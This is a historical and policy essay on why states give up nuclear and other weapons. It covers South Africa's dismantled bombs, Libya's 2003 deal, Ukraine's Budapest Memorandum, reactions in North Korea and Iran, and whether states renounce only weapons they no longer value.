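De Klerk still kept the programme secret. The treaty did not require him to reveal weapons that no longer existed, and *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993) reports that the expert committee had advised against publicity. The American scholar Mitchell Reiss wrote the article with South Africans from the Atomic Energy Corporation and the ANC. It cites the political transition and the harsh inspections then under way in Iraq as reasons. The second reason must have arisen later, since those inspections began in 1991.

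While South Africa kept its bomb programme secret, the ANC and some foreign governments suspected it of hiding enriched uranium, and de Klerk complained that the allegations in the press were turning into a campaign. On 24 March 1993 he told parliament about the six bombs and invited inspectors to see everything. Officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before. *De Klerk's bomb story 'incomplete'* (Carlin, 1993) reported suspicions that de Klerk had still not told the whole truth.

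### Reconstructing the uranium record

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations and the treaty's members, began inspections in South Africa in November 1991. It had sent 22 missions by September 1993, according to its report *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Its hardest task was to check how much highly enriched uranium the country had produced.

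Enrichment separates uranium-235 but does not create it, so the amount entering a plant in natural uranium must equal the amount leaving in the enriched product and depleted waste, plus losses. When the inspectors calculated this balance for South Africa's two enrichment plants, they found a discrepancy. *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, by the IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, acknowledges that the discrepancy could have meant that uranium-235 was missing.

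It could also have come from bad measurements of the waste. Stumpf explains that more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium held far more uranium-235 in total than the bomb-grade stock. The material had little value, so nobody had mixed or measured it carefully. If the waste held ten times as much uranium-235 as the bomb-grade stock, a 5 per cent error in measuring it would equal half of that stock, or the uranium-235 in about three of South Africa's six bombs.

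The inspectors therefore estimated how much enriched uranium the pilot plant, which had supplied the bombs, could have made. They went through thousands of daily operating records to see how many of its separating units had been running, what had gone in, and when the plant had shut down, including for months after a chemical accident in August 1979. The results agreed with the amount South Africa had declared. Meanwhile, the inspectors had examined the records more closely and reduced the gap to a size that ordinary errors could explain.

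The second plant made only low-enriched fuel for a power station, so the inspectors left it until later. They found that for one period its accounts used standard figures for the waste, while its operating records used more accurate ones. Samples from the cylinders supported the operating records, and correcting the accounts closed most of the gap.

Checking the bombs themselves was easier. The inspectors compared Armscor's records of the highly enriched uranium it had received and returned, and found that it had returned all of it. They matched serial numbers on surviving parts against the log books for each weapon. In July 1993 they watched workers fill the Kalahari test shafts with sand and concrete.

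Some gaps remained. South Africa had kept no record of dismantling the first bomb's non-nuclear parts, or of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, which officials had regarded as ordinary metal. It also refused to publish its total stock of highly enriched uranium. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, saw little sense in this, since everyone already knew the stock was enough for at least six bombs. The IAEA found no reason to think the declaration incomplete, and von Baeckmann and colleagues add that some uncertainty always remains when inspectors start work on a large existing programme. The uncertainty would have been far greater without the operating records and South Africa's cooperation.

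### Why they stopped

Stumpf concludes that a state which arms itself against a threat may disarm once the threat has gone. South Africa fits this fairly well, because the Cubans agreed to leave before de Klerk decided to disarm. De Klerk's speech also mentioned the fall of the Berlin Wall, but that came two months after he had told his aides that the bombs must go. The lesson does not fit Sweden or Switzerland, because the Soviet Union was at least as well armed when the two countries signed the treaty as when they started their programmes.

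Levite gives most of the credit for nuclear restraint to the United States, which he thinks created a political climate that discouraged would-be nuclear powers. This helps explain why Sweden gave up its programme, since it could count on some American protection and buy American reactor technology. It explains South Africa's case less well. The United States cut off fuel for a South African research reactor in the mid-1970s, and Stumpf thinks this pushed the government towards the bomb and lost the United States what influence it had. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* adds that South African leaders believed the threats of punishment but saw no point in giving in, because they expected to be punished for apartheid anyway. That would also explain why joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty became attractive once de Klerk intended to end apartheid.

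Cost mattered more in Sweden and Switzerland, where the bomb would have taken money from conventional forces, than in South Africa. The South African programme was cheap, and nothing suggests that de Klerk scrapped the bombs to save money. Stumpf puts the total at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. Foreign Affairs gives about 750 million rand, less than half a per cent of defence spending. The ANC doubted such figures because the Atomic Energy Corporation's budget had reached 980 million rand in a single year.

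Other scholars explain these decisions by leaders and by ideas about how respectable countries behave. Jacques Hymans argues that few leaders want the bomb badly enough to build it, and that those who do combine fear of an enemy with great confidence in their own nation. Maria Rost Rublee, who studied Sweden among other countries, gives more weight to the growing international norm against nuclear weapons. The norm probably influenced Swedish politicians, for whom disarmament became a large part of foreign policy. It influenced the Swiss voters of 1962 and 1963 much less. In South Africa a change of leader clearly mattered. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, report that the previous president, P. W. Botha, limited the programme to seven bombs in 1985 and that his government asked for talks about joining the treaty in July 1988, but under him the country kept building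 bombs.

De Klerk did not mention another likely motive, which was to keep the bombs from the ANC. By 1990 he could see that the ANC might soon govern, and *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* holds that white leaders destroyed the arsenal for this reason. The secrecy, the shredded documents and the hurry to finish before an election all fit this explanation. But the government kept the bombs' uranium, and the ANC inherited it in 1994. If the government's only aim had been to keep bomb material from its successor, it would have tried harder to get rid of the uranium. Officials reportedly did try to sell it abroad, though Stumpf assured the ANC in July 1993 that they had no intention of doing so during the transition.

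Liberman finds some support for each of three explanations of South Africa's disarmament (security, the interests of the nuclear establishment, and international pressure) and thinks one case is not enough to decide between them. The end of apartheid was probably the most important cause, because it made the other reasons matter. It gave South Africa a chance to end its isolation, which keeping the bomb would have made harder, and it meant that someone else would soon control any weapons de Klerk kept.

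### How many states have stopped

The number of abandoned programmes depends on what counts as a programme. The political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way built a widely used dataset that separates three stages. A state explores nuclear weapons when its leaders authorise a study of the option. It pursues them when it takes further steps, such as making a cabinet decision to build a bomb or developing technology that has no other use. It acquires them when it tests or possesses a bomb. By these definitions, Switzerland explored and South Africa went through all three stages. Sweden is harder to place, because its scientists worked on weapon design while its government refused to decide whether to build a bomb.

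A looser test is whether a state organised work towards a weapon and later ended it. At least ten states meet it: Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, Libya, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Even this list is disputed, since Hymans denies that Argentina's leaders ever wanted a bomb. The list excludes Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up, and several countries that did little more than discuss building a weapon.

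Far fewer than ten states gave up nuclear programmes unilaterally. Iraq stopped because it lost a war, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop. Some states stopped and then restarted, so Mattiacci and Jones model giving up a programme as one possible stage in a reversible process.

### No rival to answer

None of the three countries was in a race with a rival of similar strength. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and would have kept them whether or not Sweden or Switzerland built one. South Africa's neighbours had no nuclear programmes to halt. In the inequality set out earlier, the difference between p1 and p0 was close to zero, so each government could decide by weighing its own gains and losses.

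South Africa's gains were mostly diplomatic. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions, and South Africa returned to the IAEA's General Conference after 12 years. In June 1995 negotiators agreed on the text of a treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. They met at Pelindaba, where scientists had built the country's first bomb. De Klerk had hoped that other countries would follow his example, but no other nuclear power has dismantled its arsenal.

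Argentina and Brazil are a better guide to what rivals do, because each had been suspicious of the other's nuclear work for years. They opened their sites to each other in stages during the 1980s, rather than relying on setting an example, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect nuclear sites in both countries.

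## Libya, Ukraine and what other states concluded

South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs as its main military threat was receding, and nobody has attacked it since. But Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. Ukraine sent the last of its inherited Soviet warheads to Russia in 1996, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

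A state that disarms may lose protection it later needs. In the inequality set out earlier, L therefore has to cover the security the state loses over many years, including against threats it cannot yet foresee. Other governments also watch what happens to a state that disarms, and may become less willing to give up their own weapons.

Libya and Ukraine both bargained before they disarmed, so neither is a clear example of unilateral restraint. But a state that disarmed without a bargain would face the same risk later, and would have no promise to appeal to.

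### What Libya had by 2003

Muammar Gaddafi seized power in 1969 and began seeking a nuclear bomb the following year, at first by trying to buy one from China. In 1986 American aircraft bombed Libya and hit one of his homes. From then on he wanted the bomb mainly to deter the United States, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of American and British government pressure on Libya.

Libya planned to enrich uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. Each one enriches the gas only slightly, so a weapons programme needs thousands of them linked in chains called cascades. Libya bought its equipment from a black-market network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

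The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes how far Libya's nuclear program got. In 1997 Libya received 20 centrifuges of an old type and parts for another 200. It began installing three cascades, the largest with 64 machines, but had finished none of them when it moved the equipment in April 2002. It also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better type, but received no rotating parts for them. Khan's network also supplied documents on weapon design. The inspectors found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon, and concluded that it could not have made the components for one.

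Senior officials in the George W. Bush administration called Libya's nuclear programme highly developed, according to Brookings' *Weapons Grade*. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said it was "at a very initial state", according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Says Libyan Nuclear Program in Early Stages* (2003). Later inspections support ElBaradei. But Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the programme's director both said Libya had been five years from a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, calls this clearly unrealistic in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. If Libya's leaders believed that estimate, they thought they were giving up far more than they were.

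### The secret bargain

By 2003 sanctions had badly damaged Libya's economy, and the country was producing half as much oil as in the 1970s. Early that year Saif al-Islam approached British intelligence, and secret talks with Britain and the United States began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Bush and his vice president later credited the invasion with frightening Gaddafi into disarming.

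*They Will Laugh at Us* argues that threats could persuade Gaddafi to give up his weapons programme only if he also believed that doing so would make him safer. He worried that if he admitted to having the programme, the United States would use the admission as a reason to attack him, as it had used Iraq's supposed weapons.

In October 2003 the two governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. They kept the seizure secret and privately showed the Libyans what they knew. Saif al-Islam said that this discretion convinced his father that the two governments were not looking for a pretext. Libya let in American and British experts that month, but did not admit that it had aimed to build a bomb until their second visit, in December. When American troops then captured Saddam Hussein, Gaddafi hesitated again, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned to reassure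 him. Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

The United States flew more than 4,000 centrifuges out of Libya, along with the bomb blueprints and the country's longer-range Scud missiles, according to Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*. Libya also destroyed about 3,000 chemical munitions. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libya had asked for a security guarantee and did not get one, but in June 2006 Britain and Libya signed a letter promising not to use force against each other.

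Many Libyan officials already regretted the deal when Braut-Hegghammer interviewed them. They had expected a much larger economic recovery and felt humiliated by claims that they had acted out of fear. In June 2009 Gaddafi complained that Libya had still not been rewarded, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology*.

### The intervention of 2011

An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011. In March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and a Western-led coalition began bombing his forces. Rebels captured and killed him in October. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam had told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's main worries in 2003 was that Western powers might find it easier to support a popular revolt if Libya had no nuclear programme.

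President Barack Obama and his advisers hardly discussed the 2003 bargain when they debated the intervention. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members feared intervening might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the group moved on. Britain took part in the bombing despite its 2006 letter.

Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, writes that other states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. That is very likely true, but Libya probably would not have had a usable bomb by 2011. Its leaders estimated that it would have one by about 2008, but the programme had failed repeatedly for three decades, and Western intelligence had penetrated the network that supplied it. Even with enough enriched uranium, Libya would have had to learn to build a warhead and fit it to a missile.

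Continuing the weapons programme would also have been dangerous. In 2001 Bush warned Gaddafi, through Algeria's president, that the United States would destroy Libya's weapons if Gaddafi did not get rid of them. Gaddafi gave up a small chance of acquiring a deterrent in exchange for several years of better relations with the governments most likely to attack him.

### Who controlled the weapons in Ukraine

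Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the third-largest arsenal in the world. After the tactical weapons were moved to Russia, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained, with 176 long-range missiles and 44 bombers. In *The Disintegration of the USSR*, Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) discuss what Ukraine could have done with these weapons. They start from Mariana Budjeryn's history *Inheriting the Bomb*, and Budjeryn replies to their comments.

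Only Russia's president had the briefcase and codes needed to launch the missiles. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, shared a spoken code with the general who commanded the missile forces in Ukraine, and the general was not to carry out an order from Moscow without it. Kravchuk could block a launch if the general stayed loyal, but he could not order one. Ukrainian troops guarded the stored warheads. Budjeryn originally wrote that Moscow still ran the central storage sites, but corrected this after Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, pointed out the mistake.

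Budjeryn thinks Ukraine could have taken control of the nuclear weapons with some effort, but that they would not have been a good deterrent. As she explains in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022), the Soviet Union had built the missiles to fly 10,000 kilometres or more, so they were badly suited to threatening a neighbour. That objection is weaker for the bombers' cruise missiles, which had much shorter ranges.

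Upkeep was a greater problem because the warheads contained tritium, a radioactive gas that loses half its strength every 12 years, and Ukraine could not replace it, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Could Ukraine Have Retained Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (2022). Ukraine had some of the world's best missile factories, but it could not enrich uranium, extract plutonium or make warheads. It would have had to build plants for all three while its economy was collapsing, and probably without the Western aid and loans it received after agreeing to disarm. NTI's *Risky Business* therefore calls what Ukraine gave up "at most, a nuclear option".

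### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine's parliament declared in July 1990, before independence, that the country intended to become non-nuclear. Budjeryn calls this a completely voluntary step. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and politicians also saw that they could not leave the Soviet Union while Moscow commanded missiles on their soil.

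Ukraine's declaration was a unilateral promise, but the country disarmed under terms that Kravchuk, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on in January 1994. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia and receive reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in them. The United States would pay to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers.

On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum with it. The three states promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They had already made most of these promises in the UN Charter and other agreements. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine and set no penalty for breaking it. Ukrainian negotiators had wanted a stronger guarantee and knew they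 had not got one.

In March 2014, as Russian troops took over Crimea, Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum. The American and British foreign ministers met the Ukrainians in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, who was also in the city, did not attend. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had plainly broken its promises under the memorandum, but the United States and Britain could say that they had kept theirs.

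### Whether Ukraine should have kept them

Yurii Kostenko led the members of parliament who wanted to keep the strategic weapons, and he believed the weapons made Ukraine safer even if it could not fire them. This is plausible, since Russia could not have been sure how long Ukrainian engineers would need to get around the locks. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed nuclear weapons to keep the peace with Russia. Russia's invasions have made both men's views look much stronger.

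Budjeryn still thinks Ukraine was right to disarm. If it had kept some of the weapons, she writes in a passage quoted by Responsible Statecraft (2023), "it is doubtful whether it would be a country at all". Pifer agrees that keeping them would have lost Ukraine the Western support it relied on in the 1990s, but adds that the decision might well have been different if its leaders had seriously expected a Russian invasion. Budjeryn found little sign that they did, and the most outspoken supporter of keeping the weapons seemed more interested in deterring the United States.

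Ukraine would have needed years to turn the nuclear weapons it inherited into a working deterrent, and both Russia and the United States would have tried to stop it. If it had succeeded, it might have been much safer in 2014. But its leaders had good reason not to take that risk in 1994, when the danger from Russia seemed remote and isolation would have done immediate harm.

A review published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that it was "all but impossible" for Ukraine to keep its nuclear weapons, but argues that the United States should have done more to help Ukraine build its own security once they were gone.

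### What North Korea and Iran said and did

On 22 March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that Libya's disarmament had turned out to be "a mode of aggression" (Workers World, *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*). That month, 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* predicted that anyone in the North Korean leadership who favoured giving up nuclear weapons would now keep silent.

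North Korea had made its main decisions long before. It announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear bombs in 2006 and 2009. It was also worried about an American attack well before Libya disarmed. The Nautilus Institute's *Supporting Online Material*, a collection of North Korea's nuclear statements, includes its October 2002 call for a non-aggression treaty with the United States.

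So Libya's fate cannot have caused North Korea to build the bomb, though it may have made the leadership less willing to give it up. It also gave North Korea a convenient argument for a policy it already had. Kim Jong Un met Trump in 2018 and 2019 to discuss denuclearisation but kept his weapons. He now has about 60 warheads and material for at least 30 more, according to an estimate cited in Croucher's *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man* (2026). In November 2026 he called for more weapons, days after ignoring Trump's offer to meet, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

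Iran also criticised Gaddafi's decision in 2011, as The National Interest's *Nuclear Weapons and the Libyan Intervention* reported. Yet in 2015 Iran made a similar trade, accepting strict limits on its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, though it kept much more of its programme than Gaddafi had. Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Since then a growing number of Iranian clerics and officials have called for a bomb, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, which draws on New York Times reporting. In September members of parliament submitted a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill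 to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). On 23 November the head of parliament's security committee said members were ready to pass such a law urgently, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026).

President Masoud Pezeshkian still supports a purely peaceful programme, and the secretary of Iran's national security council said around the start of November that "no new decision has been made yet". Iran's debate is better evidence of changing minds than North Korea's statements, because people who once accepted the ban on nuclear weapons now oppose it. But they are mainly reacting to attacks on their own country, not to what happened to Libya or Ukraine.

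### Public opinion in South Korea and Ukraine

For years, opinion polls in South Korea have found clear majorities in favour of the country having its own nuclear weapons. Majorities already held this view before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and North Korea's growing arsenal and doubts about American protection could be enough to explain it. South Korea's government has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

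The historian Robin Möser says recent polls suggest that the failure of the Budapest Memorandum has revived support for nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Ukrainians have a more direct reason than anyone else to regret disarmament, but Ukraine has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty either. Survey respondents in both countries can favour a bomb without having to accept the sanctions, cost and danger their governments would face if they tried to build one.

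Budjeryn expects that governments will find it harder to use promises like those made in Budapest to persuade others to disarm. That seems likely, but it would be hard to observe, because the effect would be that some agreements are never reached.

### Whether disarming invites attack

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers have invaded very few of them. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet warheads in the 1990s, and Russia has not attacked either. Möser, drawing on Budjeryn's book, points out that the former Soviet republics' willingness to disarm depended heavily on their relations with Russia, and Ukraine's were the worst. Losing nuclear protection matters most to a state with a powerful enemy and no ally. Sweden, which had given up its nuclear programme decades earlier, responded to the invasion of Ukraine by joining NATO.

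Trying to get a nuclear weapon can also provoke an attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either country had a weapon. Park and Kidron (2026) argue in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* that Israel's readiness to use force stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran, while South Korea's refusal to risk a war let North Korea succeed. In June 1994, the South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with Clinton not to bomb North Korea's main nuclear site. Fourteen years later, he privately told an American diplomat that he regretted doing so.

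Their argument probably overstates the effect of force. Libya's programme failed without an attack on its nuclear sites, and Perry World House concludes that bombing and pressure have not yet ended Iran's. But they are right that a state is in most danger after its enemies discover the programme and before it has a weapon. Libya and Ukraine would both have had to get through such a period to gain a deterrent.

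Before it was attacked, Iran had enriched uranium to nearly the level needed for a weapon but had not built one, hoping that uncertainty about its intentions would deter its enemies. Supporters of an Iranian bomb point out that stopping short did not prevent the attacks. The attacks are evidence against staying close to a bomb without building one, but Iran had not disarmed, so they provide little evidence about how safe it would have been with no programme.

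When a country that protects others disarms, the later harm could also fall on its allies. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, warns that if the United States unilaterally gave up its nuclear weapons, states that rely on its protection might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build their own. Libya and Ukraine had no allies that relied on them in this way, so their experience can't be used to estimate how large that harm would be.

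## Whether states give up only weapons they do not value

Britain gave up a largely obsolete stock of poison gas in 1956, Nixon gave up biological weapons that his advisers thought had little use, and Bush withdrew nuclear shells that his allies wanted gone. Heather Williams makes the general claim in her 2026 article on disarmament that states have repeatedly disarmed weapons they no longer needed, but "they have almost never disarmed weapons they still valued". If she is right, a government is very unlikely to hold back from anything it thinks important to its security.

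### Disarmament, obsolescence and replacement

Williams distinguishes disarmament from obsolescence. Disarmament is a deliberate process in which a state reduces its stock of a weapon and its reliance on it. Obsolescence is the condition of a weapon that no longer has much strategic use, usually because something newer does the same job better. Obsolescence can come first and make disarmament easy. Williams calls this disarmament by replacement, and her examples include crossbows, cavalry, zeppelins, dreadnoughts (the big-gun battleships of the early twentieth century) and biological weapons.

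In an earlier seminar, Williams contrasted this account with two others. One is that states disarm when law and public revulsion make a weapon unacceptable, and the other is that they disarm when political tensions ease. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. In 1969, protest led to the review of the American biological weapons programme, and the weapons' low value largely decided the result.

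Replacement explains less than Williams suggests. Nuclear weapons could provide the deterrence that biological weapons were meant to provide, but they had been able to do so for two decades before Nixon renounced biological weapons. South Africa gave up its six nuclear bombs without replacing them, because the threat had receded and its government wanted to end the country's isolation. The broader claim that states give up only what they no longer value covers more cases and is the one worth testing.

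### What a list of renunciations leaves out

Suppose governments consider giving up 20 weapons, regard ten of them as nearly useless, and give up only five of those ten. This fits the claim that states give up only weapons they do not value, but something besides low value must explain why they gave up those five and kept the other five. A list of renunciations would not show this, because it omits the useless weapons they kept.

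Williams examines two cases in detail, zeppelins and biological weapons, and both ended in disarmament. Explaining why states show restraint also requires cases in which someone proposed it and the government refused, as the United States did with the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and multiple-warhead missiles in 1970.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb. It would use an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei, and it could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue it.

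The General Advisory Committee (1949) replied on 30 October that none of its members would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although they gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of the eight members present wanted an unconditional American commitment not to build it. They feared that it could become "a weapon of genocide" and thought that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They expected that preparations that reached the testing stage could be detected even without inspectors.

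The committee also recommended making more atomic bombs, including small ones for the battlefield. In Williams's terms, the advisers believed the United States already had a substitute for the Super, so the Super's military value was low. The commission told President Harry Truman that it could not settle the question itself, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work on the Super would go ahead.

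*New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) recounts that supporters of the bomb won the argument by warning that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. By participants' accounts, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it and, when told they could, decided he had no choice. The advisers had judged the bomb's value by what it would add to the American arsenal, while Truman considered what it would mean to be without one if the Soviet Union had it.

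Soviet scientists had been working on a hydrogen bomb for years. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), a small group began theoretical studies in June 1946. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on details of early American ideas, which Soviet leaders took as a sign that the United States might be making major advances. That June they ordered their main weapons laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. By the end of the year the physicist Andrei Sakharov had thought of the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

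An American halt in 1950 therefore could not have prevented Soviet work from starting, but it might have affected its pace. Goncharov notes that Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, made no new administrative decisions about the hydrogen bomb from the summer of 1949 until the day of Truman's announcement. The first atomic test, which was occupying the same laboratory that summer, may have caused the delay instead. Work also continued at lower levels of the project, and the laboratory's chief assigned more theorists to it in December.

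*Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) reports that Sakharov later rejected the idea that the United States could have reached an agreement with Moscow. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have exploited it either way. Eisenhower and Sagdeev found in *Sakharov in His Own Words* (1990) that he felt closer to Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's chief American advocate, than to Oppenheimer. Sakharov was a junior scientist in 1950 and did not know Stalin's plans, but his opinion is hard to dismiss because he was a critic of the Soviet leadership by the time he wrote.

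Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) that the United States could have waited safely even if the Soviet Union had ignored American restraint. He reasoned that the United States would have detected the Soviet test of August 1953, which got part of its energy from fusion, and begun a crash programme. With better computers and three more years of theoretical work, it would have tested a full hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

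In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have tested its own full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it actually did. Neither side would then have gained a dangerous lead, because building a large stock of weapons takes years after a first test. The United States would also have had many atomic bombs, including a design as powerful as 500,000 tons of TNT. York thought the Soviet test would more likely have slipped to 1957 or 1958, because Soviet designers would not have had the American Mike test of November 1952 to show them that a much better design existed.

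Later evidence weakens York's more hopeful case. He suggested that Soviet scientists may have learned from Mike's fallout, but Holloway reports that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike, though the test made their work more urgent. They found a workable design only in early 1954, after their main alternative had failed. Without Mike they might have taken longer, but probably not because they lacked its fallout. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that American tests gave other countries essential information, but its clearest example is Britain, which worked out the key to the design from the debris of a Soviet test.

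Sakharov's objection does not weaken York's worst case. Sakharov argued that p1 in the inequality set out earlier was close to zero, which York had already assumed. York argued that L, the security the United States would lose, was small. He thought an agreement had much less than an even chance, but that avoiding the weapon would have been worth some small risk. With hindsight he was probably right about the risk, but in January 1950 nobody in Washington knew how far the Soviet programme had got.

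### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s American engineers developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The military wanted them to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and cover more targets. The United States first tested them in August 1968. On 9 April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a non-binding resolution urging President Nixon to propose that both countries suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. Within months the Air Force began deploying the Minuteman III, which had three warheads.

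MIRVs give each side more reason to fire first in a crisis. For example, two countries might each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker might need two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force can destroy only 500 silos. If every missile carries ten, it can destroy all 1,000 with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. A country that introduces MIRVs therefore endangers its own missiles once its rival copies them.

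The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban in 1970. The American proposal would have stopped testing and deployment but required inspections inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet proposal would have stopped production and deployment but allowed testing, which the Soviet Union needed in order to catch up. Neither side accepted the other's terms. Each side could observe flight tests from outside better than any other stage, and the United States had already carried out many of them.

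The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. It had 308 SS-18s, its largest missiles, and each eventually carried up to ten warheads. That was enough in theory to aim three warheads at each of the 1,000 American Minuteman silos. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world."

The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them. By then the armed forces had found other uses for the extra warheads. The Soviet Union copied MIRVs and came to value them too. When START II required Russia to scrap its land-based multiple-warhead missiles, critics in the Russian parliament called them essential to parity, according to RealClearWire's *Restraint or Escalation* (2026). Supporters of the treaty replied mainly that Russia could not afford to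 keep them.

An American pause in MIRV deployment in 1970 might well have failed, because Soviet designers wanted MIRVs and had not yet tested them. But the United States would have given up little, because the Soviet Union had only one small missile defence system, around Moscow, and deployment could have resumed quickly if Soviet testing had started.

### Measuring value before the decision

The thesis becomes circular if the only evidence that a state did not value a weapon is that it gave the weapon up. It needs evidence from before the decision, such as military advice, budget requests or votes in parliament. By that standard the American biological programme supports Williams well, because the science advisers and the National Security Council put their low opinion of the weapons in writing before Nixon's announcement.

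In the table, "value" means how much the holder's officials thought the weapon was worth at the time, as far as the evidence shows. "Danger" covers accidents, loss of control, and the risk that others would copy the weapon. The table leaves out Libya and Ukraine because they bargained before they disarmed.

| Case | Value to the holder | Substitute | Stage of modernisation | Danger to the holder | Rival's response | Durability |
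|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British chemical weapons, 1956 | Low | Nuclear weapons, American ally | Mostly obsolete | Ageing stock | Kept building | Never rebuilt |
| Test halts, autumn 1958 | Disputed | Proven designs | Both sides had just finished large series | Fallout | Matched | Under three years |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1955–60 | Low to Khrushchev, higher to many officers | Missiles, still very few | Missile force just beginning | Little | No match | Suspended in 1961 |
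| American biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Nuclear weapons | Trials complete, small stock | Copying by other states | Agreed a treaty, then expanded in secret | Still in force |
| American chemical production, 1969 | Moderate | Existing stock | Between two generations | Accidents | Kept building | Ended in 1987 |
| Swedish bomb, ended by 1972 | Disputed, then low | Conventional forces, expected American help | Design work advanced, no plutonium | Little | No direct rival | Lasting |
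| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Moderate | Proven designs | Modernisation slowing | Little | Kept testing | 19 months |
| Soviet tank and troop cuts, 1988 | High to the army | None | Large existing force | Little | Proposed a treaty | Treaty until Russia's suspension in 2007 |
| South African bombs, 1990 | Falling | None | Six bombs finished | Isolation, loss of control | No direct rival | Lasting |
| American tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Mostly low | Precise conventional weapons | Nearly complete | Low at home, greater for allies | Matched in days | No formal reversal; Russian compliance disputed |
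| American test halt, 1992 | High to the president, lower to Congress | Computer models, existing data | More than 1,000 tests done | Little | Russia had already stopped; China continued | Still in force |
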